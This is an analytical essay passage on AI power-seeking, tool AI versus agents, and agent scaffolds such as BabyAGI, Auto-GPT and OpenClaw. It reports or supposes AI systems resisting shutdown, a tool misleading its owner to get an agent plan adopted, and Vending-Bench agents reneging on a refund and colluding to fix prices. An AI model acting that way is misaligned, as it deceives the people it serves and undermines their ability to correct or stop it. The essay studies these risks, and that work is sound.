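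In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that is off can only let events take their course, while one that is on can either do the same by doing nothing or act. If the more powerful position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

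Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney answers that his results are simple but informative, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose the chess machine's expected utility is 0.8 if it stays on, 0.6 if it lets its owner switch it off, and 0 if it tries to resist and fails. It will try to resist if the chance of failure is below 25 percent.

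Tarsney also proves that no ranking of power can cover every choice and still predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to do. His proof compares two options, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. An agent can exclude one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent, each using its option as well as possible.

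| Agent | Excludes one outcome | Raises the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to exclude the bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent prefers to raise the chance of the good one. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. An AI assistant asked to find any supplier who is 10 percent cheaper is fairly easy to please, so it would mainly value protection against a few failures. An assistant asked to find the cheapest supplier in the world is much harder to please.

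The ranking problem matters less for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most expected utility maximisers would find such power attractive, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If AI agents instead face many other powerful parties, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things they want, convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do.

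One agent can also gain power without leaving less for the others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone else. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and insist on them.

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He is also unsure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of them. His paper therefore restores part of Bostrom's thesis without supporting Thorstad's strongest claim. (It also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which the scheduler with preferential gaps doesn't do.)

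### Scope, time and available actions

Whether the chess machine resists being switched off depends on how far into the future its goal extends, how much it values later results and what it can do. In a last invented example, which varies these one at a time, the machine wins six games a day and its owner plans to switch it off for good tonight. Resisting would certainly succeed, but the machine would have to give up the equivalent of 10 wins today.

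| Goal and available actions | Value of the wins it would lose | Does it resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Win today's games | 0 | No |
| Win as many games as possible, with each day counting half as much as the one before | 6 | No |
| Win as many games as possible, with each day counting 1 percent less than the one before | 594 | Yes |
| The same as the previous row, but the machine can only make chess moves | 594 | It has no way to |

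In the first row, the goal's scope ends before the shutdown, so the machine has nothing to protect. A limited goal doesn't always prevent resistance, though. Bostrom's recounting machine may keep working because some doubt remains about whether the job is finished. In the second row, the goal extends indefinitely, but the machine's time horizon is too short to make resistance worthwhile. The last two rows have the same goal and time horizon, and differ in whether the machine can affect its own shutdown.

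The three capabilities contribute unevenly to these conditions. Running long tasks concurrently extends both scope and time horizon, because some job is nearly always unfinished and part of its value lies in the future. Self-assessment can close a task or keep it open, depending on how much effort checking takes. Task trade-off determines how much of one job the system would give up to protect another. The available actions come instead from the tools and permissions people give the system and from its knowledge of how to use them.

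The five-job assistant meets all three conditions on a small scale. Its jobs last a month, the website is never finished, and it can copy files. These conditions are enough to explain the spare copy of its notes, which takes almost no effort to make. Taking over other companies' computers would also require access to those computers, a goal that could benefit from them, and less concern for the harm than for the gain.

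## Tool AI and AI services: proposals to leave the capabilities out

Omohundro's chess machine could stop people from unplugging it only if they had given it some way to do so. One proposal for safer AI is therefore to build tool AI, which computes and reports answers or plans but leaves people to choose and act. Another proposal lets AI systems act but divides the work among many of them, each with a limited job.

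### Karnofsky's route planner

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The essay explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he pointed out that Omohundro's paper on drives makes the same assumption, because its definition of AI includes having goals and acting on the world.

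Karnofsky's model for a tool is Google Maps. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other good options, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent, and Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all modern software.

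Karnofsky had sketched the design a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, selects the best one and ends with the command "report". Tallinn replied that anyone could make this an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly requests the next action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. Task-list scaffolds later did something similar with language models. Karnofsky claimed only that the tool would have no goals of its own, and he accepted that it would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

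The route planner he describes lacks all three capabilities. It weighs distance against traffic within one journey, but it never trades one task off against another. Its task ends when it displays the route, and it doesn't check whether the driver arrives.

However, Karnofsky's definition excludes only acting. The firm with five jobs could ask a tool every morning how to divide the day's computing time. The tool could keep its earlier answers and estimate how far each job has got. It would then have all three capabilities in some form, but it would still be a tool as long as employees did the work. If they ignored its advice, it could do nothing about it. The three capabilities therefore don't produce even operational autonomy in a system that cannot act.

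Karnofsky would allow a tool to become more independent. Normally it works with the data people give it, and if it needs more, it reports what to collect and why. But he would let people drop some of their reviews of data collection once experience had shown this was safe. The firm's tool might at first only draft questions to suppliers, then send them itself after three months without a bad one. A commenter on a related post asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each little step seems like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky would answer that people should test each step in its own domain. That is sensible, but a firm that did this for several years could still end up with an agent.

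### Yudkowsky's reply: the danger in the search

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had written that even a system that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't address his comparison with ordinary software. Yudkowsky gave a more detailed reply in 2012.

Yudkowsky argued that a planner for general problems cannot examine every possible action, so its answer depends on how it searches. Even a route planner takes shortcuts in its search. For Rubik's Cube, mathematicians and programmers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could do better than they did would have to do original research and write its own programs. He concluded that a powerful tool would need much the same machinery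 as a powerful agent, and that most of the difficulty of making the tool safe comes from that machinery.

A search can cause trouble by itself, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the firm asks a tool for the cheapest way to get packaging. One plan in a thousand is much cheaper than the others because it does some harm the owner didn't think to exclude, such as deceiving a supplier about future orders. The tool examines plans at random and reports the cheapest it finds.

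| Plans examined | Chance that the tool reports a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% |

A more thorough search makes the tool both more useful and more dangerous, even though the tool has no goal of deceiving anyone.

Karnofsky relies on people to reject such plans, which they can do only if they understand the plans. Yudkowsky pointed out that a full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

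Designers could try to solve this by rewarding the planner when its users end up with accurate beliefs. But then the planner may be able to score well by changing the world to match its predictions. For example, it might tell the owner that a supplier will go bankrupt. The owner then cancels a large order, which bankrupts the supplier and makes the prediction accurate.

Yudkowsky argues convincingly that a tool's plans can be harmful, but he doesn't show that the tool is an agent. In the packaging example, the harmful plan does nothing if the owner throws it away, and the tool, unlike the chess machine, doesn't try again by another route. Yudkowsky did not dismiss human approval as useless, but wrote that he had not managed to say precisely how much safety it adds.

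Tallinn asked what would stop a system from causing damage while it was still working on a hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before there was any plan to reject. A system that could get more computers might take them over to finish the calculation. Karnofsky's sketch avoids this by fixing the data and using existing hardware, so its safety depends on limiting what the system can do during the calculation as well as after it.

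### Armstrong's argument: a tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable tool may recommend turning it into an agent. Suppose a firm's owner asks the tool for the best plan the firm can carry out with its own money, energy and influence. The tool is also one of the firm's resources, and may be the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan would be. The plan needn't say so openly. It might produce an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so faithfully that it would in effect act through them.

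For this to happen, the tool has to be able to consider plans that involve itself. Google Maps can't, because it only chooses among roads. A tool that gives business advice probably can, because automating a job is an ordinary business plan. For the website, which may fail at three in the morning, an agent is better than a report, because nobody would read the report until nine. An agent is less clearly the best way to find a packaging supplier, since one good report might be enough.

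One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool's calculation but not the plan, so the tool could recommend an agent that starts work after the tool has stopped.

A more basic objection is that reporting a plan differs from wanting someone to carry it out. Whether this answers Armstrong depends on how designers score the reports. Eric Drexler distinguishes two methods in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Designers can score advice by the results it produces, which depend partly on whether the client accepts it, or by the results it would produce if the client accepted it. The following figures are invented.

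| Report | Value if the owner accepts | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan, honest description | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Agent plan, honest description | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Agent plan, drawbacks left out | 80 | 85% | 68 |

If designers score the tool by the last column, it does best by misleading the owner. Armstrong has this case in mind when he says that a tool might hide its plan to become an agent, depending on the preferences people have programmed into it. If designers score it by the second column, the tool gains nothing from persuasion, because the agent plan is worth 80 however the tool describes it. But the tool still recommends the agent plan over the ordinary one, which is worth only 60.

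The objection therefore shows that the word "want" in Armstrong's title is wrong if designers use the second kind of score. But the tool could still recommend building an agent. The owner can refuse, and the tool has no reason to resist, but a busy owner may well agree.

The second score also does not reward honesty, because the honest and misleading descriptions both get 80 points. Drexler proposes having several different systems criticise each answer, so that any one of them could expose a deception. He also warns that competition may favour the first kind of score. If developers succeed by selling the advice that people find most appealing, their systems will tend to become manipulative, even if no system has manipulation as a goal.

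### Drexler's services and a cancer project

Drexler's own model, comprehensive AI services, allows AI systems to act. A service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, for a person or another service. Each task is bounded, meaning it has a fixed scope, budget and end point. Together, the services are general because some of them develop new services, but they share no long-term goal.

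In this model, a service can know a great deal without having a large goal. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task still ends when it has translated the text. Drexler argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with a bounded task would waste effort by protecting itself or gathering resources for later, so training for efficiency should discourage both. Bostrom's example of a machine that makes a million paperclips and never finishes counting them shows why the limits have to cover checking as well as production. Drexler's services meet this condition because he requires them to finish without undue delay or use of resources.

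His example of a large project is biomedical research, which Nate Soares had used to illustrate the danger of broad goals. Soares wrote that a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that such research consists of many different tasks, including modelling biological systems, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. A project to treat one kind of cancer might go like this, with invented details:

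1. A research council sets a budget and asks several services for proposals. Other services criticise the proposals and estimate their costs and effects on patients. The council chooses two.
2. A modelling service receives data on the tumour and returns 40 candidate molecules, which completes its task.
3. A design service varies the molecules, simulates and scores the variants, and stores the results in a shared library.
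4. Laboratory services test the six best. People have to approve any experiments on animals.
5. A review service compares the results with the predictions and recommends ending one of the two lines of research. The council decides whether to do so.
6. Regulators decide whether trials in people may begin, and physicians and patients decide whether to take part.

| Capability | What the services do | What people do |
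|---|---|---|
| Task trade-off | Estimate costs and benefits and suggest options | Choose the lines of research and divide the budget |
| Long-running concurrent tasks | Store designs and results in the library | Keep the project's overall aim and decide how long it runs |
| Self-assessment | Score designs and compare results with predictions | Decide whether to continue, change direction or stop |

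The project as a whole has all three capabilities, but no single service does. The project's behaviour is consistent over several years because the council has an aim and the library keeps the results. If the council cancels the project, the modelling service is unaffected, because its task ended long ago. The design service may have half a day's work left, which gives it little reason to resist, and resisting would not be worth the effort if its designers have limited the task properly.

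This would change if the council told a management service to divide the budget for the next ten years to produce the most progress. The services would then have all three capabilities without relying on people, and a ten-year goal. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep such choices for themselves. Strategy usually allows time for thought, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even in a hurry, a person could choose from a menu of them. If the council always picked the first option, however, it would keep only formal authority.

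Drexler also grants that a large collection of services might drift towards some of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. People keep useful software and scrap the rest, and services that earn money may get more computers. He compares this with an economy, which can grow and protect itself without having a will. Such a tendency would be hard to attribute to any service's goals, and removing self-assessment from one service wouldn't stop it. Drexler leaves for further study the conditions that would keep the whole collection from behaving like an agent.

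### Ngo's doubts and Drexler's answers

Richard Ngo expects economic incentives to favour the most agentic systems, especially for broad tasks, which is a reason to doubt that developers will be content with services. In the cancer project, for example, an odd result in one line of research might explain a failure in the other. A single system that followed both could notice this, but two services that each had only their own data would probably miss it.

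Drexler answers that people also divide complex work among specialists, and that an agent doing the whole project would need all of their skills. He writes, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do all of biomedical research as a single task. The council could commission a service to look for connections between the two lines, but someone would first have to think of asking.

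Drexler expected developers to build specialised systems for bounded tasks, but the same general-purpose language model can summarise a paper, write code to analyse an experiment and draft a plan for a clinical trial. His case for bounded tasks holds up better, because developers can still have the model do each one in a separate session, with different data and no memory of the others.

Another doubt comes from Ngo's point that rich, open-ended training may select for agency. Drexler replies that systems can learn skills in open-ended settings and then apply them to bounded tasks, though he concedes that human-like learning about the world brings its own risks. His reply answers only part of the doubt, because a model trained on month-long projects might bring some of the same habits to a ten-minute job, for example by leaving notes for a later session that nobody has planned. Experiments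 could test whether this happens.

Both think an agent needs goals of large scope before convergent subgoals become dangerous. They differ mainly over whether people will have good enough reasons to give AI systems such goals.

### Gwern's economic argument

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agents, both because customers want results rather than advice and because systems that can choose their own actions will also be more intelligent. The two claims need different evidence, because customers might buy an agent that made slightly worse decisions if it saved them enough work.

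The economic claim is that people are slow, so the faster an AI system gets, the larger the share of the time its owner can save by no longer checking its work. Suppose a firm's assistant takes an hour to prepare a report and the owner takes an hour to review it, for a total of 120 minutes. If the assistant becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 66 minutes, and no further speedup can bring it below 60 while the owner still spends an hour on the review. Dropping the review would have made the original process twice as fast, but it makes the improved one 11 times as fast, because only 6 minutes remain.

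Gwern argues that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, cannot have many people in the process. He also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, he writes, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes from clicking on the wrong move.

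This is good evidence about tasks like chess, where speed matters and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but weaker evidence about the grant application. If the assistant finishes a draft on the 20th and the deadline is the 28th, an hour's review delays nothing. The owner may also know things about the firm's plans that the assistant doesn't. Drexler similarly regards human oversight of design as a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of the work.

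Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects there will always be pressure to adopt them. He also doubts that Karnofsky's original example, a route planner, is as passive as it looks. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and if too many take the same shortcut they can all end up with longer journeys. Each driver can ignore the advice, but together they carry it out almost as reliably as an agent would.

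### Gwern's technical argument

The technical claim begins with a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to report an answer, as a tool does, or take other actions when they would help. Gwern adds that for this to hold, the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough time horizon for its exploration to be worthwhile.

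He then describes several kinds of action that can improve a system's answers:

- During a calculation, it can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to continue.
- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from.
- During design, it can try different structures and settings for a new system.
- In the outside world, it can choose which experiment to run next.

Checking progress and ranking tasks can bring large benefits. Researchers who evaluate a medical trial's results as they arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. They can also get much more precise results by assigning more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate, instead of dividing patients equally.

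But most of the actions on the list take place inside the computer. Gwern counts a language model's attention to parts of its input as a kind of action, yet a model that uses attention to answer a question is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. So is a route planner that sets the length of its own search. These examples show that a good tool needs some control over its own calculations, but not that it needs access to email or a bank account.

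The claim has more force when a system needs new information. A tool that must ask permission for every experiment will learn more slowly than an agent that can run a hundred overnight. Karnofsky would allow a tool a few safe, predetermined ways to collect data, which would recover some of the loss. In one of Gwern's own examples, people who can choose the shorter of two queues wait much less in the worst case than people who join a queue at random, and letting them choose among three or more adds comparatively little. By analogy, a tool with a few approved actions might get much of the benefit of an unrestricted agent, though this would vary by task.

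Language-model agents that write and run code or send email are now ordinary products, which fits the economic claim. Their popularity does not establish the technical claim, because customers may be paying to save time rather than to get better answers. Testing the technical claim would require giving the same model the same task and computing budget, with and without the freedom to act, and comparing the results. Some systems also fall between Gwern's two categories. The scale that Feng and colleagues published in 2025 includes agents that work independently but need a user's approval for some actions. A firm that buys one gives up some of the speed of a fully independent agent but keeps some of the protection of a tool.

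In Gwern's proof, an agent matches a tool on tasks where acting does harm only if it can recognize those tasks. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not do so reliably. An owner whose agent has the same weakness may still be better off with a system that stops after giving its report.

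## BabyAGI and Auto-GPT: adding a ranked task list to a language model

In March 2023, two small open-source projects built something close to Tallinn's "master" program around OpenAI's language models. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, gave the model a ranked list of tasks. Auto-GPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, gave it web access, files and a step in which it criticised its own plans. The projects are the most direct test of the argument so far because neither changed the model, so it can be compared with and without the additions.

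### BabyAGI's loop

In its original form, BabyAGI was a script of 140 lines, and Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, wrote that he did not mean to imply it was AGI. The user supplies an objective. The script then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, together with the objective and some context from earlier work. Whatever text comes back counts as the result.
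2. It stores the result in a database that can find entries with similar meanings.
3. It shows the model the result and asks for new tasks that would serve the objective.
4. It sends the model the whole list and asks for a better order.

LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with the company's own software, includes the prompts. The step 3 prompt specifies that new tasks must not overlap with those already on the list. The step 4 prompt includes an instruction to consider the objective and the line "Do not remove any tasks." No prompt has the model check whether the objective has been met. The loop runs until it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or indefinitely if the user doesn't set one.

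BabyAGI therefore had the three capabilities to very different degrees. It could put tasks in order, but it couldn't choose to put less effort into one or drop it, so it had little more than Simon's queue. It kept many tasks open and had a memory, but it had almost no self-assessment. Of Simon's four ways for a goal to end, it had only impatience, and the user had to set the limit.

The memory was also limited. LangChain's version stores each result, but when it looks up earlier work for step 1, it retrieves only the task names. If an earlier task was to check the temperature, the model receives the name of that task but not the temperature.

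### A weather report in three rounds

LangChain ran the program with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco and a limit of three rounds.

| Round | Task | Result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, the last of which is to publish the report | 5 tasks, with writing the report in third place |
| 2 | Gather data on the day's temperature range | 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit | 9 tasks, with writing the report in eighth place |
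| 3 | Check the current weather | 65 degrees and clear, with a range of 60 to 70 | The run ends |

The program had no access to weather data, so the model made up all these figures. The range in round 3 contradicts the one in round 2, which is unsurprising if the model could see only the name of the earlier task. After round 2, the list included researching historical weather patterns and comparing them with the day's forecast, but the program never wrote the report.

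The list grew because each round removed one task and added about five. If every round adds *m* tasks, then after *n* rounds the list contains

1 + n(m − 1)

tasks. With *m* = 5, this gives 5 and 9, as in the table, and 41 after ten rounds. The list can run out only if a completed task leads to fewer than one new task on average, and a prompt that asks for new tasks every time makes this unlikely.

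LangChain's *BabyAGI* reproduces a longer run in which the program could search the web and had ten rounds to produce a short weather report. The first round produced a report of sunny weather, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity. The program had no way to detect that it had met the objective, so it continued for nine more rounds. It looked up the past month's average wind speed twice, getting 3.2 metres per second and then 2.7. It also gave itself the task of making graphs, which it had no tool to draw. It returned only a caption as one result, and in another it wrote that the forecast could be seen "in the graph created".

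This list grew to 12 tasks and then shrank to 6, apparently in part because the model's answers broke off mid-sentence and any tasks after that point were lost. These demonstrations with one objective can't show how often BabyAGI failed, but they do show how, and the causes are visible in the code.

### Auto-GPT's plan, criticism and action

Auto-GPT had more of what BabyAGI lacked. The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents it as an attempt to make GPT-4 pursue "whatever goal you set" fully autonomously. According to Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the first prompt contains a summary of what the program has done so far, which at the start is just "I was created". The prompt also includes an instruction for the model to keep criticising its own behaviour. The model has to answer in six parts: thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism, a remark to the user and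 an action. The scaffold then carries out the action and prompts the model for the next one.

Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, gave the program goals about allocating an investment portfolio. The program began by reasoning that it needed information on the current state of the market and should search Google. Corin hadn't listed this sensible subgoal, which resembles the ones GPS set for itself.

The self-criticism is weak because the model writes it in the same answer as the plan, before the action has had any effect. It can point out flaws in the plan but can't take the result into account. The model can assess the result only in the next round, from the summary, and if it misreads the summary, nothing else corrects the error.

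*On AutoGPT*, a blog post from the weeks after the release, reports that the program tended to get distracted or stuck in a loop and to leave work half-finished. Most of the successes people reported were things GPT-4 could do without it. Significant Gravitas expected such problems and asked anyone who got good results in a complex business setting to share them. In the tests of other agents described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a run ended whenever the agent treated the task as complete, even if it hadn't done anything.

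Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* page, and it is not a fair basis for judging present-day agents.

### Loops in later agents

Later models repeat failed actions less often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sorted 31 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4 and 32 by one based on o1, a later OpenAI model, by cause. Over a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of the 32 for o1. However, half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting unchecked work, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. Part of the difference may be that o1 failed on harder tasks.

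Agents still repeat themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted the runs in which an agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4 percent of one model's runs and 28.9 percent of another's. The second model also kept returning to plans that had failed, while the first was more likely to give up.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) gives an example of a bounded task becoming an endless one. An agent had to reduce the price of a product by 10 percent. It calculated the new price correctly and entered it, but instead of saving the change, it kept reducing the price until step 30. If each cut was 10 percent, ten of them would leave the product at about 35 percent of its original price. The agent had lost track of which step it was on, though someone who saw only the price might suspect it of trying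 to ruin the shop.

Developers often deal with this by putting some of the self-assessment in ordinary code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard limit on steps, such as 50, a check for whether the agent's state has stopped changing, and a check for repeated actions. With *a*ᵢ as the action at step *i*, the last of these reports a loop when

aᵢ = aⱼ for some i < j, with j − i ≤ W

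where W is the number of steps the check looks back. An action here includes its details, so entering a price of 90 dollars and then one of 81 count as different actions. The check would therefore miss the shop agent, and the state check might too, because the price keeps changing. The step limit would catch it. But a step limit is a poor fit for a job like keeping a website running, which has no last step and involves doing the same thing over and over.

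### Holding to a goal for a long time

An agent can also drift gradually from one goal to another, which is harder to see than a loop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a simulated trading environment. They gave each agent an explicit goal and then exposed it to pressure towards a competing one. An agent could drift by doing the wrong thing or by failing to do the right one, for instance by keeping shares it had bought for a different purpose. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) in the hardest setting.

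The drift went along with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record. This complicates step 2 of the argument, in which memory carries the agent's standard from one day to the next, because memory also carries the agent's habits. An agent that has spent a week looking for supplier discounts has a long record of that work and only one line of instructions saying that the grant application matters more.

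*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests all three capabilities together in a simulation where an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with 500 dollars, pays a fee of 2 dollars a day, and has to order stock, set prices and track deliveries. Each job is simple, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a final net worth that averaged about 2,218 dollars across five runs. In its worst run, it finished with 476 dollars, less than it started with.

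In one failed run, the agent wrongly believed that its stock had arrived. When it couldn't find the stock, it decided that the business had failed and tried to close it, which the simulation doesn't allow. The daily fee continued, and the agent tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. Nobody had assigned that goal. The agent reached it by misjudging its own progress early on and then taking reasonable steps from that false belief. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, filled up. This suggests that more memory would not have prevented them.

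In February 2026, Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged about 8,000 dollars in a revised version, again starting from 500. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with the others to fix prices. These are unassigned subgoals in a full sense, because they were effective means to the assigned goal and nobody had listed them. The agent's instructions, which were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, explain much of this behaviour. Even so, the contrast with the FBI report favours step 3, because the stronger agent did objectionable things while keeping track of its task, whereas the weaker one did strange things when it lost track.

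### OpenClaw, an assistant on a timer

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, is meant to keep running, whereas the agents in these tests stop when the test ends. It runs on the user's own computer and receives instructions through ordinary messaging apps. According to its documentation, a "heartbeat" prompts the model at a regular interval, every 30 minutes by default. The model then reads a checklist in a text file and acts on anything that needs attention. If nothing does, it returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the scaffold normally hides from the user.

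The assistant runs on the timer and takes its tasks from the checklist, although it can look as if it has initiative because it may send an unprompted message about a calendar clash. The default instruction is not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier conversations. This is nearly the opposite of BabyAGI's prompts, which required new tasks every round and did not allow the model to remove any.

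However, the checklist is an ordinary file, and users can let the assistant revise it. The assistant then writes some of the instructions it will follow half an hour later. If it adds "check supplier prices" because the user once complained about packaging costs, the new item is still a means to something the user wants. After several months of revisions, it might be hard to tell which items came from the user. Such an assistant is closer than BabyAGI to the robot nursemaid that builds its own motive-generator, though a user can open the file and delete items.

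### Does the scaffold supply the agency?

A language model does nothing until it is prompted, so a scaffold adds something. That could be agency itself, or only the opportunity for the model to use abilities it already has. One way to find out is to keep the scaffold the same and change the model. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested four models in an Auto-GPT scaffold on 134 text-based household games and 50 shopping tasks. In one game, for example, the agent has to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. A shopping task counted as a success only if the product, its options and its price all matched the request.

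| Model in the scaffold | Games won | Shopping successes | Share of purchases that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% | 35% |
| Claude | 8.2% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% | 14% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% | No purchases |

Vicuna, a smaller open model, couldn't produce answers in the required format. GPT-3.5 bought something in 86 percent of the shopping tasks and was usually wrong, while GPT-4 bought something in only 68 percent. The scaffold included the same instruction to self-criticise for every model, but whether a model could follow it depended on its capability.

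The scaffold still made a difference. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five suggestions from a small program trained on shopping, its success rate rose from 24 to 32 percent, even though the program alone did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. A random suggestion cut GPT-3.5's rate from 12 to 6 percent. With only 50 tasks, differences of a few points are weak evidence, but the gap between GPT-4 and the others in the games is too large to be due to chance.

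*On AutoGPT* argues that models like GPT-4 have no goals in their basic form and that people turn them into agents by wrapping code around them. It also discusses Sarah Constantin's view that the result is only a pale shadow of an agent. She thinks a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and a goal that stays the same when its understanding of the world changes. The post replies that years of tinkering with the code could probably produce such a stable goal. Developers have since also trained models to persist (the Hugging Face incident involves such agents), so one can no longer assume that an agent's persistence comes from the code around it.

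In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness, which they define as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. In one kind of task, the model has to build a high tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. They first test the model on separate parts of the task, such as measuring blocks and carrying out a plan. From these results they estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities, and compare that estimate with its actual performance.

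Suppose, with invented figures, that a model should score 80 points given its abilities, acting at random would score 20, and the model scores 65. It has gained 45 of the 60 points between random behaviour and full use of its abilities, or 75 percent. A weaker model that could score only 40 points, and did, would reach 100 percent, so it would be more goal-directed, though less useful.

Most of the models tested fell short of full goal-directedness. For example, a model might stop measuring too soon, even though it could measure well. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the model to try harder had only a moderate effect. This suggests that goal-directedness depends largely on the model, and that a scaffold can't add much by telling it to persist. Step 2 is therefore a matter of degree, since a system can rank its tasks and check its progress while using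 only part of its ability on any of them. The measure covers only assigned goals, so a high score is not evidence of self-direction.

### Whose goals are on the list?

BabyAGI added the task of comparing the day's temperature with the historical average because the comparison was supposed to help with the weather report. Nobody had requested it, so it fits the definition of an unassigned subgoal. Nakajima did write the prompt used to generate new tasks, but that prompt contains nothing about averages. If such a general instruction counted as assigning the comparison, every subgoal of every planner would count as assigned.

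The more important difference between BabyAGI and the chess machine is what their subgoals were about. None of the tasks in LangChain's runs was about keeping the program running, even though the three-round limit prevented it from producing the report. The prompts included the objective, the tasks and a recent result, but not the limit. The model probably had a lot of information about computers and how people switch them off, unlike the Remote Agent. But it had no information that this applied to its own task, and without tools it could only write text. An Auto-GPT user could supply the missing aim directly. *On AutoGPT* describes ChaosGPT, a version that its creator told to destroy humanity. The goal came entirely from the creator, and ChaosGPT did not achieve it.

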